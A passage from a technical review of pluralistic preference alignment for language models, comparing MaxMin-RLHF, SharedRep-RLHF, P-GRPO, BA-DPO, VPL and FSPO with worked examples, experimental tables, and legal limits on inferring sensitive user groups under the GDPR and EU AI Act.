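At each iteration, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and makes a PPO update using that group's reward. When the groups conflict, the updates switch back and forth between them. GR-DPO instead adjusts the groups' weights gradually, based on each group's loss on recorded comparisons.

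Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this with GPT-2 on film reviews. A majority of 80% preferred positive text and a minority of 20% preferred short text. A sentiment classifier and response length supplied the judgements. Training on a single reward produced positive text that was longer than the minority wanted. The max-min policy produced text that was both positive and short, although the paper shows these results only in charts. A compromise was also easy in this task because each group was largely indifferent to what the other cared about.

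The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and the opposed preferences from Personalized Soups, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each training set had 30 annotators from each of two groups. EM had placed every annotator in the right group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy's responses to the base model's. In the last column, the first preference in each pair belonged to the majority.

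| Preference | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary level | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| PhD level | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The max-min run apparently used equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Max-min beat it by 8 points on PhD-level answers and by 0.8 to 2.9 points on everything else. The test had only 50 prompts, so two points is about one prompt. The much larger gains over the last column reflect both the method and the balanced data.

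One policy beat the base model for both sides of a conflict, probably because training improved the responses in ways that both groups liked. A win rate against the base model cannot show how far each group is from the policy it would get if developers served it alone. The paper's theorem is about that distance.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a group's alignment gap. This is the penalised reward that the group would get from its own best policy $\pi_u^*$, minus what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward. Chakraborty and colleagues give the lower bound

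$$\text{gap}_u \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}$$

where $\eta(u)$ is again the group's share of the population. The proof relies on these premises:

1. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward that is a linear function of known features of the prompt and response. The feature vectors have length at most $D$.
2. The data are unlimited, and one reward of this form reproduces the pooled preferences exactly.
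3. Group $u$ is distinctive. There is another group $j$ such that $u$'s preferences are further from $j$'s than those of any remaining group, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between these distances. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is simply the distance between them.
4. The features vary enough for different parameters to produce different rewards. The constant $\lambda$ measures this.
5. The policies give every response a probability of at least some $c > 0$, and $L = 1/c$.

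The pooled preferences must differ from group $u$'s by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. For group B, this is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, which equals the difference between 0.69 and 0.20. Different preferences require different reward parameters, which lead to a different policy. That policy gives group $u$ a lower penalised reward than the group's own best policy does.

The second premise is generally false when there are more than two responses, because no single set of scores can then reproduce the pooled probabilities. The algebra also has two slips. One step squares the distance between reward parameters but not $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, which makes the bound too large. Another drops the normalising constants $Z(x)$, which wrongly implies that adding a constant to a reward changes the policy.

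The conclusion survives these problems, because the closed-form solution gives the gap exactly:

$$\text{gap}_u(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u^*(y \mid x)\big)$$

The gap is zero only if $\pi$ is the group's best policy. This is true however the developer trained the policy, so it also applies to a max-min policy. If two groups have different best policies, no group-blind policy can have a zero gap for both.

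In the two-group example, let $\beta = 1$ and let the reference policy give a and b equal probability. The policy trained on the pooled reward has a gap of 0.17 for group A and 0.56 for group B. If each group's rewards average zero across the two responses, the max-min policy produces each response half the time. Its gaps are 0.51 for group A and 0.22 for group B, so it mostly transfers the loss from B to A.

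The theorem therefore supports the claim that a pooled reward fails distinctive groups. It supports conditional policies at least as strongly as it supports max-min, because a conditional policy can reduce every group's gap to zero. Chakraborty and colleagues want one model for everyone, and they choose a compromise by the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. That is an ethical choice, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to other compromises.

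### Whether one group's reward can be compared with another's

The assumption that each group's rewards average zero affects the result. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so a developer can add any constant to a group's rewards for a prompt without changing the group's predicted choices. But the constant can change which group has the lowest reward.

Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change how well they fit the judgements, but it can change which policy is best for the worst-off group. Suppose the policy produces response a with probability $q$ and there is no KL penalty. With rewards centred at zero, group A's average reward is $1.10(2q-1)$ and group B's is $-0.69(2q-1)$, and the lower of the two is highest at $q = 0.50$. If each group's worst response counts as zero instead, the averages are $2.20q$ and $1.39(1-q)$, and the lower is highest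 where they are equal, at $q = 0.39$. Adding 5 to group B's centred rewards would make group A the worst-off at every $q$, so the policy would always produce response a.

In a trained reward model, the constant depends on details such as initialisation that are unrelated to anyone's welfare. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that the data do not determine any group's constant, but argue that a linear reward makes comparisons well defined. A linear form can fix the constant, but only by assuming that the zero point of the features is equally good for every group, which comparisons between responses cannot test.

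A better approach is to measure each group's regret, its shortfall from its own best outcome. The constant cancels because it appears in both the best outcome and the actual one. In the example, the regrets are $2.20(1-q)$ for A and $1.39q$ for B, and the larger regret is smallest at $q = 0.61$. Chidambaram and colleagues do this in EM-DPO, which uses EM to train a DPO policy for each latent type of annotator. A second stage, MinMax-DPO, then combines these policies to minimise the largest regret.

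Regret that includes the KL penalty equals the alignment gap, so a developer can calculate it from the groups' policies without knowing the constants in their rewards. With $\beta = 1$, the best compromise produces $a$ 58% of the time and leaves both groups with a gap of 0.35.

Comparing regret across groups still assumes that a margin of 1 means as much to one group as to another. But a Bradley-Terry margin reflects how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. If half of group B's judgements were coin flips, its recorded preference for a would be 0.35 instead of 0.20, and its margin would shrink from −1.39 to −0.62. Without the KL penalty, the policy with the smallest worst regret would then produce a 78% of the time instead of 61%. Careless labelling therefore reduces a group's influence under this objective, whereas it can give a group too much influence under worst-group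 loss.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) distinguishes translation independence (adding constants to rewards does not affect the choice) from scale independence (multiplying them does not). Regret has only the first property. Nash bargaining, which the paper also discusses, has both. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over their minimum rewards. In the example, this product is proportional to $q(1-q)$, so the policy produces $a$ half the time, whatever the margins. The drawback is that a strong preference counts no more than a mild one.

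*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyses Nash, average and worst-off objectives and finds that their errors shrink at the same statistical rate, so the amount of data available gives little reason to prefer one over another. The choice of objective mainly determines whose welfare the policy promotes.

### When the worst-off group is also small

The max-min objective protects a small group as much as a large one, but it doesn't add data for training the small group's reward model. If the group with the lowest reward has few comparisons, the policy optimises hardest for the least reliable reward. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities that made up 1% to 20% of the data. The minority's scores worsened as its share fell, and they came close to the majority's only when its share was about 20%.

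Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups have some preferences in common. It replaces each group's separate reward parameters $\theta_u$ with

$$\theta_u = B w_u$$

The columns of the matrix $B$ represent $K$ shared traits, such as a liking for correct answers, and $w_u$ holds the weight group $u$ gives each one. Everyone's comparisons help train $B$, so a small group's data only have to determine $K$ weights. The groups must be known in advance, although a developer could first find them with EM.

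Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound for each group that shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, rather than the number from that group. This seems too optimistic, because only a group's own comparisons provide information about its weights. As stated, the bound would give a group with no data the same guarantee as every other group.

They tested the method on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In both tasks, the groups overlapped by design. For mathematics, the majority valued brevity more than correctness, while the minority valued correctness but cared most about answers that ask guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

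| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped at every minority size tested on film reviews, but on mathematics it helped only when the minority was 10% or less. With a 5% minority, it raised the win rate against the policy trained on true rewards from 4.9% to 25.3%, but with a 20% minority it lowered the win rate from 31.7% to 22.8%. This is probably because shared traits reduce the error from scarce data but prevent the model from fitting everything distinctive about a group. It is uncertain exactly where sharing stops helping, because separate rewards did worse with a 5% minority than with 1%, which is hard to explain except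 by variation between training runs.

The paper also proves, under its assumptions, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly over responses. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change that entropy but can change which group has the lowest reward, so the result cannot hold for every choice of constants. When it holds, max-min prioritises the group with the least decided preferences, as minimising the worst-group loss often does.

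Another theorem gives a number of comparisons sufficient to identify the worst-off group. This number grows roughly as the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in entropy between the worst-off group and any other. It probably overstates how many comparisons are needed in practice, since confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off does little harm to the lowest reward.

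### When training uses the wrong groups

Errors in assigning people to groups can affect training in different ways. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, measured one of them. Their method, P-GRPO, modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and judges each reward against the average of that batch. P-GRPO instead judges it against the past rewards of the user's cluster:

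$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $R$ is the response's reward, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards seen so far in cluster $p$. A mediocre reward can then count as a success for a user whose preferences are hard to satisfy.

The models had to predict which of four candidate films a person watched next, with people grouped into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. P-GRPO's accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary GRPO. This advantage shrank gradually as the researchers replaced more of the cluster labels with random ones, and it disappeared when all the labels were random. The size of the gain is uncertain, since another comparison in the paper, also with four candidate films, gives 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO.

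MaxMin-RLHF may not share this tolerance of errors, because a wrong label puts one group's judgements into another group's reward model. In P-GRPO, a wrong label changes only the baseline for a reward. The reward still depends on the film the person watched, and the prompt still contains that person's profile and history.

Even random errors in assigning annotators to groups do more damage to the smaller group. If a quarter of the annotators in the two-group example receive a random label, one in eight ends up in the wrong group. Because group A is larger, its members make up a quarter of the supposed group B. The recorded preference for *a* in that group rises from 0.20 to 0.375, and its margin shrinks from −1.39 to −0.51. Group A's margin falls only from 2.20 to 1.81.

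Average accuracy can also hide unequal results. Wang and colleagues compared P-GRPO with Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which infers hidden preferences without fixed clusters. VPL was almost as accurate, at 0.753, but the gap between its best- and worst-served clusters was 23.2 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for P-GRPO and 12.5 for ordinary GRPO. P-GRPO's gap was smallest with around 20 clusters. With very many clusters, each had too little data.

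In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested whether EM and group-robust training could handle annotators with planted biases. They signed pairs of responses with first names that signal both a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, then voted on the pairs. All three classes favoured women's names. On average, the annotators also favoured names coded as Black, but one class disfavoured them. The reference policy used each kind of name about equally often.

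The table shows the probability that the trained Qwen2.5 0.5B policy signed with a name of each favoured kind. Group-DRO here means DPO with group-robust weights, and it received the true classes.

| Policy | Woman's name | Name coded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Group-DRO | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| BA-DPO, pooled version | 0.55 | 0.61 |

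Ferrara and colleagues conclude that Group-DRO removed little of either bias, but probabilities close to 1 hide part of its effect. In log-odds, Group-DRO shifted from the reference about 42% less than DPO did on race, where the classes disagreed, and 23% less on gender, where they agreed. On Llama 3.1 8B, it shifted 48% less on race and 15% less on gender. This fits the theory that robust training mainly limits preferences on which groups conflict.

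EM-DPO put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into a single type, so it did not recover the three classes. Its lower figure for race varied widely between runs and came from mixing in another type's policy with the opposite bias. The researchers wrote their own implementations of both methods, so the results may not show EM-DPO at its best. These annotators were also harder to sort than the two groups used by Chakraborty and colleagues, which EM separated perfectly. Those groups followed directly opposed instructions, while the three classes here largely agreed and individuals within each class varied.

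BA-DPO instead has the developer name an attribute, such as the kind of name, and the model learns how much annotators favour it separately from the reward that the policy learns. Across both models, this removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that only the differences between annotators' biases can be inferred from votes. Lowering everyone's bias by the same amount and raising the reward for the attribute to match leaves every predicted vote unchanged. The developer therefore cannot tell from the data whether a preference shared by all groups is prejudiced or legitimate, and has to decide.

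## When the user's group is unknown at deployment

A developer can sort every annotator into the right group and still know nothing about a new user. A conditional policy, including one trained with GR-DPO, needs the user's group or some other description of them. A merged policy needs mixing weights. A group-blind max-min policy needs neither a user description nor mixing weights.

A developer who lacks the required input has five main options:

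| Response | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the policy fitted to the population average | Users come in the same proportions as the annotators | The user belongs to a minority with opposed preferences |
| Guess the group and serve its policy | The guess is nearly always right | A wrong guess gives the user a policy fitted to people who want the opposite |
| Weight the groups by their probability | The probabilities are accurate | Overconfident probabilities make it little better than serving the guess |
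| Serve a group-blind robust policy | Protecting the worst-served group matters more than the average | Most users get worse answers for the sake of a group that may hardly use the product |
| Ask the user | The user will answer honestly, and the answer predicts what they want | The question is intrusive, or the user is untypical of their group |

### A guess that is right 80% of the time

In the two-group example, suppose a classifier predicts each user's group from their first message and is right for 80% of the users in each group. Because group A is larger, 90% of the users the classifier places in A belong there, but only 63% of those it places in B do.

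Probability weighting combines the groups' preferences in these proportions. After a guess of A, the user prefers a with probability $0.903 \times 0.9 + 0.097 \times 0.2 = 0.83$, which gives a margin of 1.60. After a guess of B, the probability is 0.46 and the margin is −0.17. The guessed group's own policy would instead use a margin of 2.20 for A and −1.39 for B.

| Policy | Group A's log loss | Group B's log loss | Average |
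|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.451 | 1.011 | 0.619 |
| Guessed group's policy | 0.554 | 0.773 | 0.620 |
| Groups weighted by probability | 0.428 | 0.810 | 0.542 |
| Group-blind robust, margin of zero | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| True group's policy | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.378 |

Serving each user the policy for their guessed group gives no average benefit, even though four in five guesses are right. A wrong guess raises the loss from 0.33 to 1.47 for a member of group A and from 0.50 to 1.86 for a member of group B, which cancels the gains from the right guesses. Probability weighting uses the same guesses and achieves about a third of the possible improvement.

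The advantage of weighting grows as the guesses get worse:

| Accuracy for each group | Guessed group's policy | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.619 |
| 70% | 0.741 | 0.586 |
| 80% | 0.620 | 0.542 |
| 90% | 0.499 | 0.476 |
| 100% | 0.378 | 0.378 |

At 50% accuracy the guess carries no information, so every user has a 70% chance of being in group A, and weighting again gives the pooled margin of 0.80. Without any signal about the user, the pooled policy that conditioning was meant to replace therefore has the best average.

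However, averages don't show which group gains. Group B does slightly better when the developer serves the guessed group's policy than under weighting, because weighting favours the larger group. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group can also use the guess. With margins of 0.73 after a guess of A and −0.94 after a guess of B, both groups have a loss of about 0.61, which is lower than under the zero-margin policy. Even the average loss is slightly lower than under pooling.

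Log loss also penalizes overconfidence, which matters less if users only see the answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, serving the guess and weighting both give users the response they prefer about 72% of the time, a small gain over the 69% under pooling but well below the 87% with the true group. If the guesses were less than about 76% accurate, even users placed in group B would more often prefer response a, and giving them response b would do harm.

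Training the conditional policy on the classifier's guesses instead of the true labels is a simple way to get probability weighting. The probability-weighted margin then has the lowest loss for each guess, provided the classifier makes the same kinds of error on users as on annotators. A merged policy can use the group probabilities as mixing weights. Under the linear approximation, this gives an average loss of 0.545, slightly above 0.542 because merging averages margins rather than probabilities.

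Asking users for their group is most useful when the guess is least certain. Learning the true group lowers the expected loss by 0.25 after a guess of B but by only 0.11 after a guess of A. If the developer asks only the 38% of users placed in group B, and they answer truthfully, the average loss falls from 0.542 to 0.446, which is nearly 60% of the reduction from asking everyone.

Information from the user may still not help the model much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) added an explicit user profile to personalised reward models and found that whether it helped depended on the base model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the profile helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and topic.

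### Inferring preferences from a few choices

The user's own choices can replace a question about group membership. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are a user's judgements, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto \eta(g) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid g)$$

A single choice of b over a lowers the probability that the user belongs to group A from 0.70 to 0.23. Averaged over all users, one judgement reduces the log loss on the next similar pair to 0.507, so it helps more than the 80% guess. Four judgements reduce it to 0.412 and eight to 0.384, close to the 0.378 reached when the group is known. These figures are a best case because they assume that the developer knows each group's preferences exactly and that the new pair divides the groups the same way as the old ones.

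Conversation can supply similar evidence. A user who asks for a shorter version has in effect compared two answers and preferred the shorter one. This evidence is harder to interpret, because the user may want a short answer only this time.

An early method for learning this kind of inference for language models is variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed for users whose group nobody has recorded. It represents a user by a short vector of numbers, $z$, instead of a group label. An encoder network reads a set $C$ of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over that vector. A reward model then scores responses given $z$. Training maximises

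$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over users and their comparisons. The first term rewards vectors that predict the user's other choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a fixed prior $p(z)$, which stops the encoder from claiming more certainty than the comparisons justify.

The policy also receives $z$. To train it, the developer draws values of $z$ from the prior and optimizes the policy for the matching reward. At deployment, the encoder infers $z$ from the new user's answers. Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards for different values of $z$ had very different scales, because comparisons don't determine scale, and that this made the policy harder to train. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others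 in the data, which amounts to a Borda count for one person.

They trained policies only on simulated control tasks, such as moving to a user's favourite location. In the language experiments, they tested how accurately the reward model predicted choices:

| Simulated users | Base model | Pooled reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
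| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four types, each with a different criterion | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The data for the two types contained only pairs on which they disagreed, so a pooled model could hardly beat chance. Each user answered between two and eight questions from a fixed set. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of these answers, VPL still beat the pooled model. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information and VPL did as well as the pooled model, which matches the calculation for a 50% guess.

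Because the encoder outputs an uncertainty estimate, a developer can choose the questions whose answers should reduce that uncertainty most. In a control task, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also infers a distribution over an unseen user's preferences from a few examples. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops VPL's other main idea, a policy conditioned on a vector inferred from the user's own choices.

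### Few-shot preference optimization

Few-shot preference optimization (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts several of a user's past comparisons in the prompt instead of using a separate encoder. It then fine-tunes the policy, with DPO or IPO, to prefer the response that the same user chose on a new question. Each training step uses a different user, so the policy has to learn to infer preferences from examples. In one variant, the policy first writes a description of the user and then answers with that description in its context.

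The main experiment used 1,500 synthetic users with detailed personas. A language model that was given the user's true persona judged whether FSPO's answer or the untrained Llama 3.2 3B's answer suited the user better. The next table shows how the results changed with the number of examples. It also includes *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and the losses calculated for the two-group example. The columns use different measures, so figures are comparable only within a column.

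| Judgements per user | Two-group example, log loss | P-GenRM, accuracy | FSPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.507 | 59.8% | 65.7% |
| 2 | 0.462 | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 0.430 | 72.7% | – |
| 4 | 0.412 | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 0.384 | – | 82.6% |

P-GenRM stopped improving after three examples, while FSPO's win rate against the untrained model rose another ten points between four and eight. Ordinary IPO, apparently without any user examples, won 72.4% of the time against the same model, so FSPO with one to four examples was no better than ordinary preference training and beat it only with eight. VPL reached 67.3% in the same test. When FSPO first wrote a description of the user, its win rate rose to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% of a model given the true persona.

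These synthetic users were unusually consistent. Singh and colleagues refined each persona until it led to clear choices, which reduced the average uncertainty about a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 on the log-loss scale. In the two-group example, the uncertainty is 0.38 even when the user's true group is known. Real people would probably need to give more examples to show a pattern.

Fifty real people also tested FSPO. They first judged some pairs of answers to supply the examples, then compared answers to 11 further questions. They preferred FSPO's answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the untrained model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the preference data. The study did not include ordinary IPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

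### Smaller gains with real disagreement

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models. It split 1,287 participants into people whose data trained the models and unseen people who supplied only a few examples. For unseen people, the personalised methods VPL and GPO had essentially no benefit, predicting 64.0% and 64.2% of choices, compared with 64.2% for a pooled reward.

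The paper's own method, Meta Reward Modeling, did slightly better. It describes each user's reward as a weighted combination of two shared reward functions. Training optimizes the starting weights so that one small adjustment, based on a new user's comparisons, gives good predictions. For a user with no comparisons, the method falls back on the starting weights. It reached 65.2% on unseen users, but with a newer pretrained reward model. With what appears to be the same underlying model as the other methods, it reached 64.9%, 0.7 points better than pooling.

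One reason may be that participants had only about six conversations each, half of which the researchers kept for testing. When unseen annotators supplied 50 comparisons each on Reddit summaries, the like-for-like gain was still only 1.2 points. Much of the remaining error probably comes from inconsistent choices or pairs on which people's tastes don't differ.

Meta Reward Modeling also gives more weight in training to users whose choices it predicts poorly. Its accuracy for the worst-served tenth of unseen PRISM participants was 37.9%, compared with 37.2% without this extra weight. Both figures are below chance, partly because Cai and colleagues picked out the users with the lowest accuracy. With so few test choices per person, even a random predictor would score below chance for its worst-served tenth.

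Models can also use the examples without correctly inferring the user's preferences from them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that receive a user's past comparisons in the prompt, then reversed which response the user had chosen in each comparison. The reversed choices imply opposite tastes, yet about 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. The models were using the examples, which greatly improved accuracy on the training data, but they may have recognised users by the questions those users had asked rather than by their preferences.

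The proposed remedy writes each comparison into the model's weights before it scores a new response:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction linked to higher reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. New responses then score higher if they resemble ones the user chose and lower if they resemble ones the user rejected. Reversing every comparison reverses the total weight change, and in a test this changed about 78% of correct predictions.

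This method correctly predicted 75.4% of choices on the dataset with two simulated user types. VPL scored only 50.2% in the same tests, far below the figures Poddar and colleagues reported. The gap may be due to the different base models, or to the original experiments drawing users' questions from a small fixed set, which makes users' answers easier to compare. Developers should therefore run the reversal test on their own systems, since a model that receives personalised input may not respond to the user's choices, even if the method has good published results. Wang and colleagues did not test FSPO, which also relies on comparisons in the prompt.

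### When the mix of users changes

Even when the developer can guess a user's group well, a policy can become poor if the population changes. Suppose group B grows from 30% to 50% of users and the developer does not update any of the policies. The average loss rises to 0.73 under the pooled policy, 0.66 when the developer serves the guessed group's policy, and 0.62 under probability weighting. Once group B exceeds 43% of users, the old pooled policy does worse on average than a policy with a margin of zero.

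Probability weighting is the easiest to correct, because group shares enter Bayes' rule separately from the evidence about the user. Replacing the old shares with the new ones lowers its average loss to 0.60 and requires no new preference data. A policy trained directly on guesses reflects the old shares, so it needs an adjustment or further training.

The developer can estimate the new shares without knowing anyone's group. If the classifier still has 80% accuracy, it places a proportion $0.8s + 0.2(1-s)$ of users in group B when the true share is $s$. If this proportion rises from 38% to 50%, $s$ has risen from 30% to 50%. The estimate is wrong if the classifier's accuracy has changed too, for example because new users write differently.

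The worst-group objective of Ramesh and colleagues allows for any change in the groups' shares, but not for a new group or a change in what an existing group wants. ROME, the regression method of Liu and colleagues, has a setting that limits how far the assumed shares can move from a baseline. By default, the baseline gives every latent group an equal share. A developer who expects only modest changes can set a tight limit and give up less average performance.

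### Users who fit several groups, or none

People belong to many groups at once, and their preferences need not be an average of what those groups want. Older women, for example, may share a preference that neither older people nor women in general have. Liu and colleagues note that defining every such combination by hand produces many small groups.

Group probabilities differ from mixed preferences. A 50% chance of belonging to either group means the developer is uncertain which group the user belongs to, and further evidence should settle it. A user who belongs to both groups may never fit one better than the other.

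Bayes' rule can still assign such a person to one group with high probability. Suppose a user is indifferent between responses like a and b and, over 20 similar pairs, chooses each type ten times. This record fits group B badly but group A even worse, so the probability of group B rises to 99.3%. Serving group B's policy then gives the user a log loss of 0.92, compared with 0.77 under the pooled policy and 0.69 with a margin of zero. More evidence makes the error worse because the calculation only compares how well the two groups fit.

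A developer can guard against assigning a user to a group that doesn't fit by adding a broad "none of these" group, or by checking how well the most likely group predicts the user's choices in absolute terms. If it predicts them worse than the pooled policy does, the pooled policy is the safer default. VPL's continuous vector can better represent users who fall between groups, but it can still be misleading for a user unlike anyone in the training data.

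Users may also claim to belong to a group when they don't. This is often harmless. A student who claims to be a physicist to get a more technical explanation is indirectly stating a preference, and a setting for technical detail would remove the reason to pretend. A false claim matters more if it gives access to something risky, such as advice on drug doses meant for doctors. The developer then needs to verify the claim or apply the same safety rules whatever the user says. Where false claims are common but harmless, the developer can treat a claim as the output of an imperfect classifier and weight the groups by how often such claims are true.

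### Legal limits on sensitive labels

Some of the most obvious group labels are legally sensitive. Article 9(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, by default, the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs". It also covers trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 9(2) lists exceptions, including the person's explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. A user who mentions their religion while asking for a recipe has probably not given that consent.

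The prohibition can extend to inferences. The EU's Court of Justice considered the online publication of officials' declarations of interests, which could name a spouse or partner, in Case C-184/20 (2022). It held that data from which someone's sexual orientation can be deduced indirectly also falls under Article 9. A classifier that guesses a user's politics from their messages, as in the 80% example, would therefore face a serious legal obstacle even if nobody asked about politics. Gender, age, income and education are not listed in Article 9, although other data protection duties and discrimination law may apply to them.

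A voice assistant that infers a user's group from their voice could fall under Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that use biometric data to categorise people individually and infer traits such as race, political opinions or religion. A text classifier would normally fall outside this ban because it doesn't use biometric data.

California puts more of the burden on the user. Section 1798.121 of its Civil Code lets people tell a business covered by the law to limit its use of their sensitive personal information, which includes ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health. The right does not apply when the business collects or processes this information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. Guessing a user's group to personalise answers has that purpose, so the exception does not cover it.

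Liu and colleagues cite legal restrictions as one reason to limit the use of sensitive attributes. One version of ROME uses these attributes to help set the weight of each latent group's model, but not as inputs to the models themselves. This may satisfy a rule against using an attribute directly in a prediction, but under the GDPR the developer would still be processing the attribute.

Inferring a preference for short answers carries less legal risk than inferring a religion, and it is closer to what the policy needs. Article 4(4) of the GDPR still counts automated prediction of personal preferences as profiling, which needs a lawful basis like any other processing of personal data. A latent group could also correlate closely with religion or politics without anyone intending it. A developer with sensitive labels for a consenting test sample could check for this before using the groups.

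## What each approach costs and how well it can be steered

Even a developer who knows what every user wants has to pay for the training runs, storage and computing time needed to serve users differently. A user's setting is also useful only if the model responds to it as the user expects.

### Training costs

The table compares the approaches with the older method of retraining a model for each trade-off between rewards.

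| | Retraining for each trade-off | Conditional policy | Soup | GR-DPO | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies to train | One per set of preference weights | One | One per reward | One | One |
| Reward models | One per reward | None with DPO, at least one with PPO | None with DPO, one per reward with PPO | None | One per group, refitted in every EM round |
| Labelled data | Comparisons for every reward | Comparisons marked with the group or preference | Comparisons for every reward | Comparisons marked with the group | Several comparisons per annotator, without group labels |
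| Weights to store | One model or adapter per trade-off | One model | One base model and one adapter per reward | One model | One model |
| Running cost | One model | One model with a longer input | One model if merged, more if the adapters stay separate | One model with a longer input | One model |
| Adding a group or preference | A new series of runs | Usually more training, on old and new data | One new expert | More labels and retraining | A new reward model and retraining |

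Rame and colleagues claim that soups need fewer training runs than retraining for each preference weighting. Soups need one run per reward, so four rewards take four runs, whereas a fine grid of weightings takes 286. To measure the difference with two rewards, they retrained models with 11 different weightings, drew some at random and gave each simulated user the best model drawn. Averaged over users with every possible preference weight, retraining matched the soups only when many more than two models were drawn.

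Soups still require a search if nobody knows the right mixing weights. Trying 286 mixtures of four experts on 500 prompts means generating 143,000 responses. But the developer only has to do this once, because they can store each mixture's average score on each reward and then look up the best mixture for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of those rewards.

Merging has a less clear advantage in training compute over a conditional policy, which covers every trade-off in one run. Jang and colleagues argue that the compute needed for personalized soups grows linearly with the number of preferences, while the compute needed for Prompted-MORL grows exponentially. When they went from 8 to 16 combinations of preferences, the soups needed two new experts, but Prompted-MORL needed retraining on all 16.

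With $d$ dimensions and two options in each, there are $2d$ preferences and $2^d$ combinations of them. But Prompted-MORL trains one policy for all the combinations, so the compute it needs depends on how many of them that policy must be trained on. The original experiment made one pass through 10,000 prompts, each with one preference from every dimension. If the combinations were equally common, each preference appeared about 5,000 times. With 20 dimensions, each preference would still appear about 5,000 times, but the prompts would cover less than 1% of the roughly one million combinations.

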